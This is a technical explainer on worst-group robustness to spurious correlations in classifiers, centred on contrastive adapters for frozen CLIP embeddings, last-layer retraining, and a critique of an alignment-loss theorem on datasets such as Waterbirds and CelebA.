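In one experiment in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers of different sizes on the frozen features of a small image network, which is close to the adapter setting. They gave rare Waterbirds groups extra weight, so that errors on them counted for more. The best classifier was too small to fit all the training data and had a worst-group test error of 26.6%. Among those large enough to fit all of it, the best had an error of 42.4%. Their explanation is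 that large models tend to learn whichever solution needs the least memorising. A classifier that uses the background has to memorise only the 240 birds on mismatched backgrounds, while one that uses the bird has to memorise every bird that is hard to recognise, and there may be more of those.

They then varied the data in a simulation with 3,000 examples. Large models did badly on the worst group only when the common groups were much bigger than the rare ones and the spurious feature was also a clearer signal than the real one. When the groups were equal in size, large models did best.

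Imbalance hurts when the rule a classifier learns from the common pictures is wrong for the rare ones. This fits Zhang and Ré's results better than group size alone does. Both kinds of training helped on Living-17, which has balanced groups, but also on CIFAR-10.02, which is far from balanced. Every class in CIFAR-10.02 includes pictures from both source collections, so knowing a picture's source is little help in telling whether it shows a ship or a frog. What a classifier learns from the common pictures therefore carries over to the rare ones.

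### The embeddings often hold the answer

A low worst-group score could mean that the embeddings lack the information needed, or that the classifier on top uses them badly. To distinguish the two, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained ResNet-50 networks on Waterbirds in the ordinary way and then tested them on birds against a plain grey background. One network had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on the normal test pictures and scored 93.7% on the grey ones. Another, trained on data with no mismatched birds, scored 38.4% and 94.0%. Both networks could recognise the birds, but the background had more influence on the final classification.

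The remedy, deep feature reweighting, leaves the trained network alone and replaces only its last layer, the linear classifier that turns the embedding into an answer. Kirichenko and colleagues discarded the old layer and fitted a new one on a small set $\hat{D}$ in which all groups are the same size:

$$\min_{w}\ \frac{1}{|\hat{D}|}\sum_{(x,y)\in\hat{D}} \ell_{\text{CE}}\big(w^\top e(x),\,y\big) + \lambda \lVert w\rVert_1$$

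Here $e(x)$ is the frozen embedding, $w$ the new layer and $\ell_{\text{CE}}$ the cross-entropy loss. The last term pushes weights towards zero, so the layer drops unneeded features. They took $\hat{D}$ from the validation data, keeping all of the smallest group and a random sample of the same size from each other group. For Waterbirds, this gives four groups of 133 pictures, or 532 in total. They repeated the fit on ten random samples and averaged the weights.

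Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds, from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, and from 55.6% to 70.1% on CivilComments. Average accuracy fell by about four points on both image datasets. The method needs group labels only for the small balanced set.

If the fault lies in the last layer, retraining the whole network to protect the worst group may be unnecessary. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) compared an ordinary Waterbirds network with one trained by Sagawa and colleagues' worst-group method. Worst-group accuracy was 68.8% for the ordinary network and 90.6% for the other. After the last layer of each was replaced in the same way, the figures were 91.1% and 90.0%. The specialised training had improved how the network weighted its features but had hardly changed the features themselves.

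Izmailov and colleagues also tested networks that had never trained on Waterbirds, which is their most useful test for someone with a frozen model. A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet reached 88.2% with a new last layer. A larger network, trained on a bigger version of ImageNet, reached 94%, and training it on Waterbirds as well added almost nothing. Izmailov and colleagues advise against using Waterbirds as the main test of what a network has learned, because the bigger ImageNet includes many of the same kinds of bird. An adapter's high Waterbirds score may likewise be due in large part to what the pretrained model had already learned about birds. CelebA is a harder test. The best network not trained on it reached 88.3%, compared with 92.2% for the best one that was.

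Zhang and Ré's results give direct evidence about CLIP. To use deep feature reweighting without group labels, they first predicted each image's class, then treated the correct and incorrect predictions as two groups to balance. On CelebA, the resulting linear classifier reached 89.6% accuracy on the worst group, while an ordinary linear probe on the same embeddings reached 11.9%. On Waterbirds, the best version reached 63.9%, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary probe. On Living-17, it reached only 46.7%, below the ordinary probe's 53.3%.

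### Where the information runs out

Some embeddings do lack the information a classifier needs. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on images with a handwritten digit on top and a car or truck below, where the digit perfectly predicted the vehicle. The network learned the digit, which was easier, and they could not recover the vehicle from its embedding with high accuracy. They could recover it when the digit predicted the vehicle only 99% of the time.

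Medical and satellite images are less artificial examples. Izmailov and colleagues tested chest X-rays in which most patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest drain, a spurious feature that shows the treatment rather than the disease. Retraining the last layer often helped little, which suggests that the old layer already used the available features well. On FMoW's satellite images, the best worst-group accuracy they reached was 50.6%. Both kinds of image look very different from ImageNet photographs.

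A network can also lose information before its last layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, fitted the new classifier on features from every layer instead of just the last, and got significantly better worst-group accuracy on several standard datasets. People who receive only a final embedding from a company's interface can't use this method.

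Even when a model contains the needed information, retraining its last layer is not enough by itself to make use of it. LaBonte and colleagues had reported gains from retraining on held-out data without first balancing it by group, which suggested that some of the benefit did not depend on balancing. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) examined the source of these gains by varying the size of the rare groups from 5% to 100% of the common ones, separately for the original training and the retraining, while holding the amount of data fixed. Retraining helped significantly only when the held-out data was better balanced than the original training data, and it hurt when the held-out data was less balanced. The earlier gain on Waterbirds came from the validation set, which was already balanced.

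Hill and colleagues also found that methods without group labels can succeed by balancing the groups indirectly. One such method gives extra weight to examples that a first network got wrong, which come disproportionately from the rare groups. Contrastive adapting similarly uses a frozen CLIP model's mistakes to choose which examples to pull together.

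## How does contrastive adapting work, step by step?

A contrastive adapter has nearly the same structure as an ordinary one. Zhang and Ré mainly changed how it is trained, by adding a contrastive loss and giving extra weight to examples whose initial predictions were wrong.

### The adapter

Let $D$ be the length of an embedding and $H$ the number of hidden units, meaning the numbers that the first layer passes to the second. The adapter computes

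$$f(u) = W_2^\top\,\sigma(W_1^\top u), \qquad W_1 \in \mathbb{R}^{D\times H},\quad W_2 \in \mathbb{R}^{H\times D}$$

As before, $u$ is a sample embedding and $\sigma$ is the ReLU function, which sets negative numbers to zero. The class embeddings stay as CLIP produced them.

Zhang and Ré used 128 hidden units for six of their nine datasets and 512 for FMoW, Amazon and CivilComments. They chose 128 as a rule of thumb and did not tune it. They also applied batch normalisation between the two layers, although the formula omits it. This shifts and rescales each hidden unit's values to have mean 0 and variance 1 across the current batch, then applies a learned scale and shift.

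This adapter doesn't blend its output with the original embedding, so everything it uses from a picture has to pass through those 128 units. Because its weights also start at random, an untrained adapter destroys the match between pictures and phrases that makes zero-shot classification possible. Training has to rebuild that match from labelled examples.

CLIP's ResNet-50 version has $D = 1{,}024$, so each layer has $1{,}024 \times 128 = 131{,}072$ weights and the two layers have 262,144. Zhang and Ré report 263,424 parameters in total. The remaining 1,280 match one offset for each of the 1,024 outputs plus a scale and a shift for each of the 128 hidden units. The same calculation for ViT-L/14, where $D = 768$, gives the 197,632 parameters they report.

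They describe this as about 1% of the usual number of parameters, measured against an ordinary ResNet-50 with 25,557,032 parameters, the network that earlier robustness methods retrained. CLIP is larger, and *MobileCLIP2* (2025) lists 38.3 million parameters for the image encoder of its ResNet-50 version and 63.4 million for the text encoder. *Controlling Latent Diffusion Using Latent CLIP* (2025) gives a total of 427.6 million for CLIP's ViT-L/14 version.

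| CLIP version | Adapter parameters | Share of an ordinary ResNet-50 | Share of the CLIP model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 263,424 | 1.03% | 0.26% |
| ViT-L/14 | 197,632 | 0.77% | 0.05% |

Zhang and Ré mix up the two denominators when they give the adapters' size as 0.52% to 1.03% of the frozen models'. The lower figure comes from embeddings of 512 numbers, the length that *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, gives for ViT-B/32. An adapter for that model has 131,840 parameters, which is 0.52% of an ordinary ResNet-50 but only about 0.1% of the CLIP model. The mistake undersells the method by overstating the adapters' size relative to CLIP.

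### Which examples go together

The whole procedure has seven steps:

1. Run the frozen model once on every training example and every class phrase, and save the embeddings.
2. Make an initial prediction of each training example's class.
3. Treat every wrongly predicted example as an anchor.
4. For each anchor, draw $P$ positives at random from the correctly predicted examples of the same class.
5. Find the $M^*$ examples of other classes whose embeddings are most similar to the anchor's, and draw $M$ negatives at random from them.
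6. Build a second training set in which each class has as many wrongly predicted examples as correctly predicted ones.
7. Update the adapter with the contrastive loss on some of the anchors, then with the cross-entropy loss on a batch from the second training set, and keep alternating.

The initial predictions can come from zero-shot classification, but Zhang and Ré also tried clustering. They compressed the embeddings with UMAP, which tries to keep similar items close together, and split the result into as many clusters as there are classes. The next step is to match clusters to classes, for example by choosing the pairing that gets the most labels right. A prediction is then wrong when a picture falls in a cluster matched to another class.

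Zhang and Ré used whichever kind of prediction gave the better worst-group accuracy on the validation data. That was clustering for Waterbirds and CelebA, the two best-known datasets, and zero-shot classification for the other seven. Clustering mistakes, rather than CLIP's zero-shot mistakes, therefore guide training on Waterbirds and CelebA. Clusters form around whatever dominates the embeddings, which may well be the background in Waterbirds. Neither kind of mistake identifies the groups perfectly, and Zhu and colleagues later identified the worst group more accurately with a different method.

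Suppose the initial predictions on Waterbirds follow the background exactly, so every bird on land is classified as a landbird and every bird on water as a waterbird. The anchors are then the 56 waterbirds on land and the 184 landbirds on water. For a gull in a forest, the positives come from the 1,057 waterbirds on water, and the negatives are the landbirds most similar to it, which will mostly be in forests too. The adapter has to make the gull in the forest more similar to a gull at sea and less similar to a woodpecker in a forest. Relying on the background would do the opposite, so the adapter has to rely on the bird.

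In Correct-N-Contrast, Zhang and colleagues had chosen negatives by their predictions, whereas contrastive adapting takes them from the anchor's neighbours.

Step 4 of Zhang and Ré's pseudocode omits the requirement that positives share the anchor's class. It requires only that positives be correctly classified and have a different prediction from the anchor's. With two classes the omission makes no difference, because any example outside the wrongly predicted class must be in the anchor's class. But with the 17 classes of Living-17, an ape that CLIP misclassifies as a bear could be paired with a correctly classified dog as its positive. The main text does limit positives to the anchor's class, and the method only makes sense that way.

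Step 5 also has no effect on Waterbirds at the reported settings. Zhang and Ré searched the 4,096 nearest examples of the other class, but the training set has only 3,682 landbirds and 1,113 waterbirds, so every bird of the other class is a candidate, however dissimilar. This probably does little harm, because nearly all random negatives for a waterbird on land will share its background.

On CelebA the search does narrow the choice of negatives, since a blond man's 4,096 nearest non-blond faces are 3% of the 138,503 non-blond faces in the training data. Slightly more than half of those non-blond faces are women, so random negatives would often differ from him in gender as well as hair colour. The nearest ones are presumably mostly men, which leaves hair colour as the main difference.

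### The contrastive loss

Let $\hat f$ stand for the adapter's output scaled to length 1, and let $s_x = \hat f(u)\cdot\hat f(x)$ be the cosine similarity between an anchor $u$ and another example $x$. The anchor has a set of positives $\mathcal{P}$ and a set of negatives $\mathcal{M}$. The loss first works out a fraction $q_p$ for each positive $p$, then averages the negative logarithms:

$$q_p = \frac{e^{s_p/\tau}}{e^{s_p/\tau} + \sum_{m\in\mathcal{M}} e^{s_m/\tau}}, \qquad \ell_{\text{con}}(u) = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p\in\mathcal{P}} \left(-\log q_p\right)$$

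$P$ is the number of positives, and $\tau$ is the temperature, which Zhang and Ré set to 0.1 for this loss. The fraction compares one positive with all the negatives. When the anchor is much more similar to that positive than to any negative, the fraction is close to 1 and its negative logarithm is close to 0.

With one positive at similarity $s_p$ and one negative at similarity $s_m$, the formula reduces to

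$$\ell_{\text{con}} = \log\left(1 + e^{(s_m - s_p)/\tau}\right)$$

Say the gull in the forest has a similarity of 0.2 to the gull at sea and 0.8 to the woodpecker in a forest. At a temperature of 0.1 the loss is $\log(1+e^{6}) \approx 6.00$. If training swaps the two similarities, the loss falls to $\log(1+e^{-6}) \approx 0.0025$.

The size of each adjustment depends on how steeply the loss changes. With one positive, the slope of the loss with respect to the positive's similarity to the anchor is $-(1-q_p)/\tau$. The slope is about −10 in the bad arrangement and −0.025 in the good one, so a badly placed anchor affects the weights about 400 times as strongly as a well-placed one.

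More negatives keep up the pressure for longer. With 2,048 negatives, all at similarity 0.2, and the positive at 0.8, the loss is

$$\log\left(1 + 2048\,e^{-6}\right) \approx 1.80$$

The similarities that gave a loss of 0.0025 with one negative now give a much higher loss. To get back to 0.0025, the positive's similarity to the anchor would have to exceed the negatives' by 1.36 instead of 0.6, for example with similarities of 0.8 and −0.56. In practice the negatives differ in similarity, and the nearest ones contribute most of the sum. A negative at 0.8 contributes as much as about 400 negatives at 0.2, so it makes sense to look for negatives close to the anchor.

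The adapter transforms the anchor, positives and negatives, so the step moves all of them. Because every picture goes through the same weights, a change that brings the 56 waterbirds on land closer to the other waterbirds will also move other pictures, including ones outside the training set. Ideally, a picture of a new gull in a new forest will move in the same direction.

Zhang and Ré's loss compares each positive only with negatives. It differs in this one detail from the version that Khosla and colleagues introduced, which also includes the anchor's other positives in the denominator. In that version, a positive that is already close to the anchor makes the fraction smaller for the others.

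### The cross-entropy loss

The other update compares an example with the class phrases:

$$\ell_{\text{CE}}(u,y) = -\log p_y, \qquad p_c = \frac{e^{t_c/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{C} e^{t_k/\tau}}$$

$C$ is the number of classes, $y$ is the example's true class, and $t_c$ is the cosine similarity between the adapter's output and the embedding of class $c$. The probability $p_c$ is computed as in zero-shot classification, but with the adapter's output in place of the original embedding. The temperature here is 0.01, CLIP's default. Cross-entropy has the same form as the contrastive loss, with the true class's phrase as the single positive and the other $C-1$ phrases as negatives (one on Waterbirds).

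Zhang and Ré were concerned that this loss could undo the work of the contrastive one, since most examples in a normal batch are ones that the initial predictions already got right. They therefore drew the wrongly predicted examples of each class repeatedly until there were as many of them as correctly predicted ones. If the initial predictions on Waterbirds follow the background exactly, each rare picture appears about 19 times:

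| Group | Original training data | After rebalancing |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 (73.0%) | 3,498 (38.4%) |
| Landbirds on water | 184 (3.8%) | 3,498 (38.4%) |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 (22.0%) | 1,057 (11.6%) |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 (1.2%) | 1,057 (11.6%) |

The background no longer predicts the class, because each kind of bird is now on land half the time. Landbirds still outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one, since the rebalancing is done within each class, not between classes. Ignoring the waterbirds on land now also raises the average loss much more. In the earlier example of a classifier that is 95% confident on everything else, ignoring this group added only 0.035 to the average loss, and now it adds about 0.34.

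Showing the 56 waterbird pictures 19 times each adds no new examples, and an adapter with 263,424 parameters could memorise the 56. The contrastive loss gets more out of the same pictures because each can be paired with any of 1,057 positives, giving 59,192 different pairs.

### Why the adapter needs both

The contrastive loss contains no class phrases. It depends only on similarities between the adapter's outputs, and these stay the same if one rotates all the outputs together. For a rotation $R$,

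$$(R\,a)^\top (R\,b) = a^\top b$$

An adapter trained on the contrastive loss alone could separate waterbirds and landbirds into two clusters but place each cluster nearest the other class's text embedding. It would then misclassify every image despite a perfect contrastive loss. Cross-entropy prevents this because the class embeddings stay fixed when the adapter's outputs rotate.

Cross-entropy has the opposite weakness. In a two-class task at a temperature of 0.01, the loss falls to 0.0025 once a picture's similarity to its own class phrase exceeds its similarity to the other phrase by 0.06. Moving the picture further then barely lowers the loss, even if the picture is still far from others of its class. The contrastive loss, at its temperature of 0.1, requires a gap ten times as large to fall that low, even with a single negative. It also acts directly on the distances between pictures,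 which cross-entropy affects only through the phrases. On Waterbirds, Zhang and Ré found that dropping either loss lowered worst-group accuracy for all five versions of CLIP they tried.

Contrastive adapting applies the losses in separate updates instead of adding them together, so there is no explicit weight to set between them. Their balance still depends on other choices, such as the two temperatures. The contrastive temperature was not tuned.

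### Using the trained adapter

At test time, the user computes the new picture's embedding with the frozen model, passes it through the adapter, scales the result to length 1 and picks the class whose embedding is most similar to it. Anchors, positives and negatives are used only during training, and the user can discard the training data afterward. The adapter adds about 262,000 multiplications per picture, a tiny fraction of the number needed to compute the embedding.

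To train an adapter, the user needs

- a sample embedding for each training example,
- a class label for each training example, and
- an embedding for each class phrase, from the same model.

A paid service can supply the embeddings if it embeds pictures and phrases in the same space, since the class embeddings come from phrases. For the comments and reviews, Zhang and Ré used GPT-Neo to embed both the text and the class phrases, such as "Not toxic".

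The training steps don't use group labels, but Zhang and Ré used group labels in the validation data for tuning. Someone without group labels could run every training step but could not tune the method as they did.

Each task also needs its own adapter. Training on Waterbirds does not encourage the adapter to preserve what CLIP encoded about cars or faces, and no blending step mixes CLIP's original embedding back into the adapter's output.

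### Settings and cost

Zhang and Ré used these settings for contrastive adapters:

| Dataset | Hidden units | Positives per anchor | Negatives per anchor | Neighbours searched | Maximum epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, Living-17 | 128 | 2,048 | 2,048 | 4,096 | 100 |
| CelebA | 128 | 2,048 | 2,048 | 4,096 | 50 |
| Nonliving-26, CIFAR-10.001, CIFAR-10.02 | 128 | 512 | 512 | 1,024 | 100 |
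| FMoW, Amazon, CivilComments | 512 | 2,048 | 2,048 | 2,146 | 100 |

The cross-entropy batches held 128 examples for images and 16 for text. All the adapters were trained with stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights a little after each batch. The learning rate was 0.001, the momentum 0.9 and the weight decay 0.00005.

A small dataset can't always supply the target numbers of positives and negatives. Waterbirds has only 1,113 waterbirds, so a waterbird anchor can't have 2,048 different positives, and a landbird anchor can't have 2,048 different negatives. The sampling must either repeat examples or use fewer.

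Comparing one anchor with 4,096 others is practical only because the inputs are embeddings. An embedding of 1,024 numbers takes about 4 kilobytes at standard precision, so 4,096 of them need about 17 megabytes. The same number of pictures at CLIP's usual size of 224 by 224 pixels would need about 2.5 gigabytes, plus the memory to run a large network on them. All the training embeddings for Waterbirds take about 20 megabytes, and those for CelebA take about 670 megabytes.

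Zhang and Ré trained for 100 epochs on Waterbirds with CLIP's ResNet-50 embeddings in about 30 minutes, using a machine with 14 processor cores and one Tesla P100, a GPU that NVIDIA introduced in 2016. They tried three learning rates and three values of weight decay, and training all nine combinations on Waterbirds would take about four and a half hours, not counting any other settings.

The contrastive step accounts for most of the time. Dehdashtian, Wang and Boddeti (2024), in *FairerCLIP*, timed several methods on one machine with ViT-L/14 embeddings:

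| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 157 seconds | 2,437 seconds |
| Ordinary adapter | 161 seconds | 1,924 seconds |
| Contrastive adapter | 1,202 seconds | 20,602 seconds |

The contrastive adapter took 7 times as long to train as the ordinary one on Waterbirds and 11 times as long on CelebA, where it needed 5.7 hours. Dehdashtian and colleagues were promoting a faster method of their own, but a gap this large is plausible because one anchor with its positives and negatives can put 4,097 embeddings through the adapter, compared with 128 for a whole cross-entropy batch. Training time also grows roughly in proportion to the amount of data. CelebA has 34 times as many training examples as Waterbirds and half the maximum number of epochs, so training should take 17 times as long, which matches the measurements.

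## Why should moving same-class examples together help the worst group?

Zhang and Ré based the contrastive loss on the hypothesis that if a model places one group's embeddings far from the rest of its class, a decision boundary that classifies one part of the class correctly can misclassify the other. An adapter that brings the two parts together should let one boundary classify both correctly.

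Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, one for the bird (1 for a waterbird, −1 for a landbird) and one for the background (3 for water, −3 for land). Waterbirds on water then sit at (1, 3) and landbirds on land at (−1, −3). A classifier with its boundary halfway between these two common groups gives each picture the score $b + 3s$, where $b$ is the bird number and $s$ the background number, and predicts "waterbird" if the score is positive. A waterbird on land scores 1 − 9 = −8, so the classifier gets it wrong. If an adapter shrinks the background numbers to 0.3 and −0.3, the distance between the two groups of waterbirds falls from 6 to 0.6. The score for the new halfway boundary is $b + 0.3s$, so the same bird scores 1 − 0.09 = 0.91 and is classified correctly.

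### Alignment loss and worst-group accuracy

Alignment loss measures this distance. Let $z(x)$ be the vector that the final classifier receives for example $x$. For two groups $g$ and $g'$ of the same class, with $n_g$ and $n_{g'}$ training examples,

$$A(g,g') = \frac{1}{n_g\,n_{g'}}\sum_{x\in g}\ \sum_{x'\in g'} \lVert z(x)-z(x')\rVert_2$$

This is the average distance over all pairs with one example from each group. The alignment loss of a class, $A(y)$, is the largest such average between any two of its groups. If the vectors have length 1, the distance between two of them ranges from 0 to 2, and a distance of 0.6 corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.82.

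In Correct-N-Contrast, Zhang and colleagues first measured alignment loss on coloured handwritten digits. They sorted the digits into five classes, gave each class its own colour, and varied the share of training digits that had their class's colour. As that share rose, an ordinarily trained network's worst-group accuracy fell and its alignment loss rose.

Zhang and Ré then found the same relationship across several versions of CLIP. Lower alignment loss between groups of the same class was associated with higher worst-group accuracy. Ordinary adapters sometimes failed to bring the groups together, notably on CelebA, where they also lowered worst-group accuracy. Cosine similarity showed the same pattern, but it measures nearly the same thing as distance, so this adds little evidence.

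These are correlations, and a common cause could explain them. An embedding that depends heavily on the background will both separate the groups and mislead the classifier.

### What the theorem bounds

Zhang and colleagues also proved a theorem, numbered 3.1 in their paper, that links alignment loss to the worst group. It assumes that

- the final classifier is linear, with a weight matrix $W$ whose norm is at most $B$, so it stretches distances by a factor of at most $B$;
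- the loss changes by at most $C_1$ times any change in the classifier's scores; and
- the loss lies between 0 and $C_2$.

Let $k$ be the number of groups in class $y$, and $n_{\min}$ the number of training examples in the smallest of them. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every class satisfies

$$L_{\text{worst}}(y) - L_{\text{avg}}(y) \ \le\ B\,C_1\,A(y) \;+\; 2\,C_2\sqrt{\frac{2\log(k/\delta)}{n_{\min}}}$$

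where $L_{\text{worst}}(y)$ is the expected loss on the class's worst group and $L_{\text{avg}}(y)$ is the expected loss on the class as a whole.

The proof compares every example in one group with every example in another. Both have the same class label, so their losses can differ only because their scores differ:

$$|\ell(Wz,y)-\ell(Wz',y)| \ \le\ C_1\lVert Wz-Wz'\rVert \ \le\ B\,C_1\lVert z-z'\rVert$$

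Averaging over all pairs turns the last distance into the alignment loss, which limits the difference between the two groups' average training losses. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average, then adds the second term. The class average is a weighted average of the group losses, so the worst group's loss can't exceed it by more than the largest difference between two groups.

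The theorem therefore bounds a gap in loss within one class, while the robustness gap is a gap in accuracy across the whole dataset. These can differ widely. A classifier that labels every Waterbirds picture a landbird gets both groups of landbirds entirely right and both groups of waterbirds entirely wrong, so neither class has an internal accuracy gap. Yet with groups weighted by their training proportions, its average accuracy is 76.8% and its worst-group accuracy is zero.

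A corollary covers the whole dataset, but its bound is looser. It replaces the class average with the overall average loss divided by the share of the smallest class. In the Waterbirds training set, 23.2% of the images are waterbirds, so this multiplies the average loss by 4.3. Even before adding the other two terms, an average loss of 0.2 would allow a worst-group loss of 0.86, which is higher than the 0.69 from random guessing between two classes.

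### Does the bound say anything useful?

For a contrastive adapter on a two-class task, the final classifier consists of the two class embeddings divided by the temperature of 0.01. Suppose the two class phrases have a cosine similarity of 0.9. Then $B$ is about 138 and $C_1$ is $\sqrt{2}$, so the first term is 195 times the alignment loss, or 117 when the alignment loss is 0.6. Because cosine similarities are bounded, the cross-entropy loss in this example can never exceed about 45, so the bound is more than twice the largest possible loss. To guarantee a gap below 0.1, the alignment loss would have to be under about 0.0005.

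A different loss could make the first term smaller, but the second term depends on the number of examples. For a loss scaled to lie between 0 and 1, with two groups per class and 95% confidence, the second term is 0.73 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.15 for the 1,387 blond men in CelebA. Even if an adapter moved every waterbird to the same point, the theorem would still allow a gap of 0.73. In Zhang and Ré's small-data experiment, where the smallest group had a single example, the term is 5.4, which makes the bound useless because the gap can't exceed 1.

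A bigger problem is that the theorem doesn't strictly cover a trained network. Hoeffding's inequality applies to a network chosen without looking at the examples, but the proof applies it to the training set, which the network has already learned from. For a Waterbirds group of 56 training examples and the same confidence level, the Hoeffding step would put the true error within 36 points of the training error. Sagawa and colleagues' fully trained ResNet-50 made no training errors but misclassified 40% of its worst test group, which is more than that limit allows.

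One could fix the argument by measuring the alignment loss and group losses on held-out data. Otherwise, the proof needs an extra term that accounts for how easily the network can fit its training set.

### Which Lipschitz constant?

A function's Lipschitz constant limits how fast its output changes with its input. If the constant is 5, moving the input by 0.1 moves the output by at most 0.5. Zhang and Ré write that the theorem's bound scales with the Lipschitz constant of the neural network. They argue that a two-layer adapter should have a small constant and so generalise better from few examples. For a trained Waterbirds adapter, they estimated a constant of 29.3, much lower than published estimates for larger networks.

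But the network's Lipschitz constant does not appear in the theorem. $C_1$ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss with respect to the classifier's scores, and $B$ is the norm of the last layer. The adapter affects the first term only through the distances between its outputs, which the alignment loss measures. Two adapters with the same alignment loss, final classifier and data have the same bound, even if one has a Lipschitz constant of 29.3 and the other 2,930.

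The number is also hard to interpret on its own. Multiplying all the adapter's outputs by ten would multiply the constant by ten without changing any prediction, because classification scales the outputs to length 1. The comparison with a ResNet-50 is uneven too, because a ResNet-50 takes in pixels while the adapter takes in CLIP's embeddings, and the estimate leaves out CLIP's own sensitivity.

If the adapter's output changes slowly as its input changes, a new picture whose embedding is close to a training picture's will stay close to it after the adapter. This is a reason to hope that an arrangement learned in training will carry over to new pictures. Zhang and Ré cite other work on generalisation that uses constants bounding this rate of change. The term missing from the proof would have to come from that work, because Theorem 3.1 doesn't supply it.

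### Does lower alignment loss cause the gain?

In the best test, Zhang and colleagues replaced the contrastive loss with the alignment loss itself. They trained full ResNet-50 networks rather than adapters and kept everything else the same. If closeness within a class were what mattered, the alignment loss should have worked at least as well as the contrastive loss.

The published results contain an error. For the network trained on alignment loss, the table gives a worst-group accuracy of 88.9% on Waterbirds and an average accuracy of 82.3%. Average accuracy can't be lower than worst-group accuracy, and the CelebA figures have the same problem. The two columns are probably swapped, since the text describes the contrastive version as better on both measures, which is true only after swapping them back.

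The table below includes that correction, along with versions of Correct-N-Contrast that chose their pairs differently. The third column gives an estimate of the mutual information between the embedding and the background, which measures how much the embedding reveals about the background. A value of 0 means it reveals nothing.

| Training on Waterbirds | Alignment loss | Information about background | Worst-group accuracy |
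|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, all pairs chosen by class alone | 0.693 | 0.484 | 62.3% |
| Contrastive, negatives chosen by class alone | 0.622 | 0.160 | 82.2% |
| Contrastive, negatives chosen by prediction alone | 0.667 | 0.016 | 86.1% |
| Correct-N-Contrast | 0.602 | 0.002 | 88.5% |
| Alignment loss minimised directly | 0.216 | 0.327 | 82.3% |

Direct training cut the alignment loss by almost two-thirds compared with Correct-N-Contrast, but worst-group accuracy was 6.2 points lower. On CelebA, alignment loss was also lower with direct training (0.259 vs. 0.300), as was worst-group accuracy (82.3% vs. 88.8%). So reducing alignment loss further is not enough to improve worst-group accuracy.

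Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the missing negatives. Alignment loss doesn't depend on the distance between classes, so a network can lower it by squeezing the embeddings of waterbirds and landbirds together, which leaves less room for a boundary between them. The contrastive loss prevents this by also pushing examples of different classes apart.

Worst-group accuracy correlates more strongly with information about the spurious feature than with alignment loss. Across five methods on Waterbirds, its rank correlation is −0.9 with background information and −0.5 with alignment loss. For the same methods on CelebA, where the spurious feature is gender, the correlations are −0.9 and −0.8. Five methods are too few to be sure, but the better explanation is probably that well-chosen pairs train the network to discard the spurious feature, and that lower alignment loss is mostly a side effect.

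Groups can also come together far from their class phrase. When Zhang and Ré trained an adapter for one version of CLIP with the contrastive loss alone, its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 23.1%. With cross-entropy added, it was 80.7%.

Zhang and colleagues also tested domain-adversarial training, in which a second network is trained to predict from the embedding which part of the data a picture came from, and the main network is trained to make that prediction fail. This mixes the parts together without regard to class. When the data was divided by predicted background, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 37.4%, well below the 62.6% from ordinary training.

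A classifier can also do well without lower alignment loss. In the two-number example, a classifier that ignored the background number would get every group right without moving any examples. Similarly, deep feature reweighting raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by replacing only the last layer, which left the embeddings, and therefore the alignment loss, unchanged.

*On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized* (2022) gives a similar theoretical result. It shows that, for a linear model, suitable multiplicative and additive adjustments to the loss can make the bound on worst-group error shrink exponentially as the model grows, in some settings even when the groups are extremely unequal.

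The proof of Theorem 3.1 is consistent with these results. Its first inequality depends on $\lVert Wz-Wz'\rVert$, the distance between the scores of two examples. Two groups can be far apart in directions that the classifier ignores and still get the same scores. Only the second, looser inequality uses the full distance between embeddings.

### Class collapse

If training fully minimized the contrastive loss, all the training examples of a class would end up at a single point, an outcome called class collapse. The loss for an anchor is lowest when its similarity to every positive is 1 and its similarity to every negative is −1. With two classes, placing all waterbirds at one point and all landbirds at the opposite point achieves this for every anchor.

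The alignment loss on the training set is then zero, whether the network recognises the birds or has memorised which pictures belong together. On a new picture of a gull in a forest, a network that recognises the birds will probably put the gull with the other waterbirds, while one that memorised the training pictures may still rely on the trees.

On Waterbirds, choosing pairs by class alone and choosing them across predictions lead to the same ideal arrangement, because collapse minimises both losses. Yet choosing by class alone gave a worst-group accuracy of 62.3%, compared with 88.5% for choosing across predictions. Since the minimum is the same, the difference must come from what the network learns during training. When most pairs share a background, the network can reduce the loss quickly by using the background, which it can't do when the pairs have different backgrounds.

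Collapse also erases differences within a class, such as whether an ape is a gibbon or a gorilla. That would be a serious problem in a general-purpose model, since a later task might need the distinction. It matters less for an adapter, which serves a single task and leaves the original embeddings intact. An adapter may also never fully collapse its classes, because Zhang and Ré kept the version from the epoch with the best worst-group accuracy on the validation data, even if the training loss was still falling.

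## How large were the original gains, and what produced them?

Zhang and Ré compared contrastive adapters with other methods that leave the pretrained model unchanged. They tuned every method by worst-group accuracy on the validation data and averaged the scores over three random seeds.

*Out of Spuriousity* (2024) notes that the Waterbirds validation and test sets balance the backgrounds in the same way. This tuning therefore probably raises all the Waterbirds scores without favouring one trained method much over another. But contrastive adapters had more settings to choose, including the kind of initial prediction and the number of positives and negatives, so there were more chances for one combination to score well by luck. Such luck can't explain a lead of 20 points, but it could explain a small lead on CelebA, where the validation set has only 182 blond men.

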